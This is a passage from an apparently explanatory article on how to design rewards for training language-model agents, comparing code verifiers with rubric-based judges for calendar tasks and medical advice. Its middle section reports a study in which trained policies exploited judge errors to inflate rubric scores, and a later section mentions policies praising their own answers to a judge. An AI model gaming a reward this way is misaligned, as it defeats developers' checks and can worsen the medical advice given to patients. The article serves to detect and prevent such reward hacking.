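$$R(\mathcal{E}_0)=0, \qquad R(\mathcal{E}^*)=1$$

where $\mathcal{E}_0$ is the initial state and $\mathcal{E}^*$ is a state in which the task is complete. For the dental appointment, the check must fail on the untouched calendar and pass after a correct move to Thursday. A check that only looks for an appointment on Thursday meets both conditions but would also accept an agent that left the Tuesday appointment in place. *UI-Mate* therefore adds a second stage that stress-tests and repairs the checks. A developer can do this by running each check on several plausible wrong outcomes.

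On a stable, well-tested application, a code verifier alone may be enough. Wang and colleagues added a judge because their generated applications sometimes failed, with an error rate of about 4% during training. They argue that even real services have temporary failures and partly completed requests, so the final state doesn't always show whether the agent succeeded. In their experiments, using both generally trained better policies than using either alone. When the code check is conclusive, such as when it finds that the agent deleted another patient's record, it should override the judge.

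### Medical advice

Code can check small parts of a medical answer, such as whether it states a particular dose, but not whether the answer recognises an emergency, asks about a missing symptom or explains a risk clearly. A reward based only on what code can test would leave most of the goal unrewarded, so the main reward has to come from a judge with a rubric.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this approach on medical and scientific questions. With weak judges, the training reward rose substantially, but stronger judges using the same rubric didn't confirm the gains. The policies increasingly exploited a few recurring judge errors. For example, judges marked a criterion with several parts as met when the answer satisfied only some of them, or treated something implied as stated. Splitting a criterion such as "advises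 emergency care and names two warning signs" into separate items removes the chance to exploit the first error.

Stronger judges reduced the exploitation but didn't end it, and they couldn't compensate for gaps in the rubric. Judges preferred the trained policy's answers when they had the rubric and the original model's when they didn't. During training, a developer should therefore also have judges compare answers without the rubric and have clinicians rate a sample. If those ratings fall while the rubric score rises, more training on the same reward will probably make the advice worse.

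### What laboratories report doing

Recent technical reports describe using rules to verify some tasks and models to judge others. *Step 3.5 Flash* used rules for logic, programming and instruction following, and model-based verifiers for science and mathematics. For requests without a checkable answer, a reasoning model compared each response with a fixed reference response. For research reports, a judge marked each rubric criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied.

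*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on one of its models, describes a single stage of reinforcement learning on tasks ranging from mathematics and programming to safety and conversation. NVIDIA profiled the rewards before training. According to its developer guide, such profiling can reveal failed extraction, overly strict rules and problems with partial credit.

NVIDIA also advises developers to decide first whether a deterministic verifier is enough and to add a judge only where it provides a clear signal. For new checkers, it recommends separating failed judge calls, such as timeouts, from replies that code can't interpret. Its software records failed calls in a separate file and leaves them out of the average score, so a network fault doesn't count as a wrong answer.

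*Qwen-AgentWorld* gives the judge a larger role. The judge rates each prediction from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, and the average is multiplied by 5 for a score of up to 25. Where the data has a programmed check, code gives a score of either 0 or 25. If the nine-to-one ratio of judge to code is a weighted average, failing the check lowers the score by only 2.5 points, which a prediction can recover with an average rating about 0.6 points higher. Unlike HERO, such a reward would let a fluent wrong answer outscore a plain correct one. The software removes the policy's reasoning before the judge rates the prediction, so that the policy can't use it to raise its score by praising its own answer.
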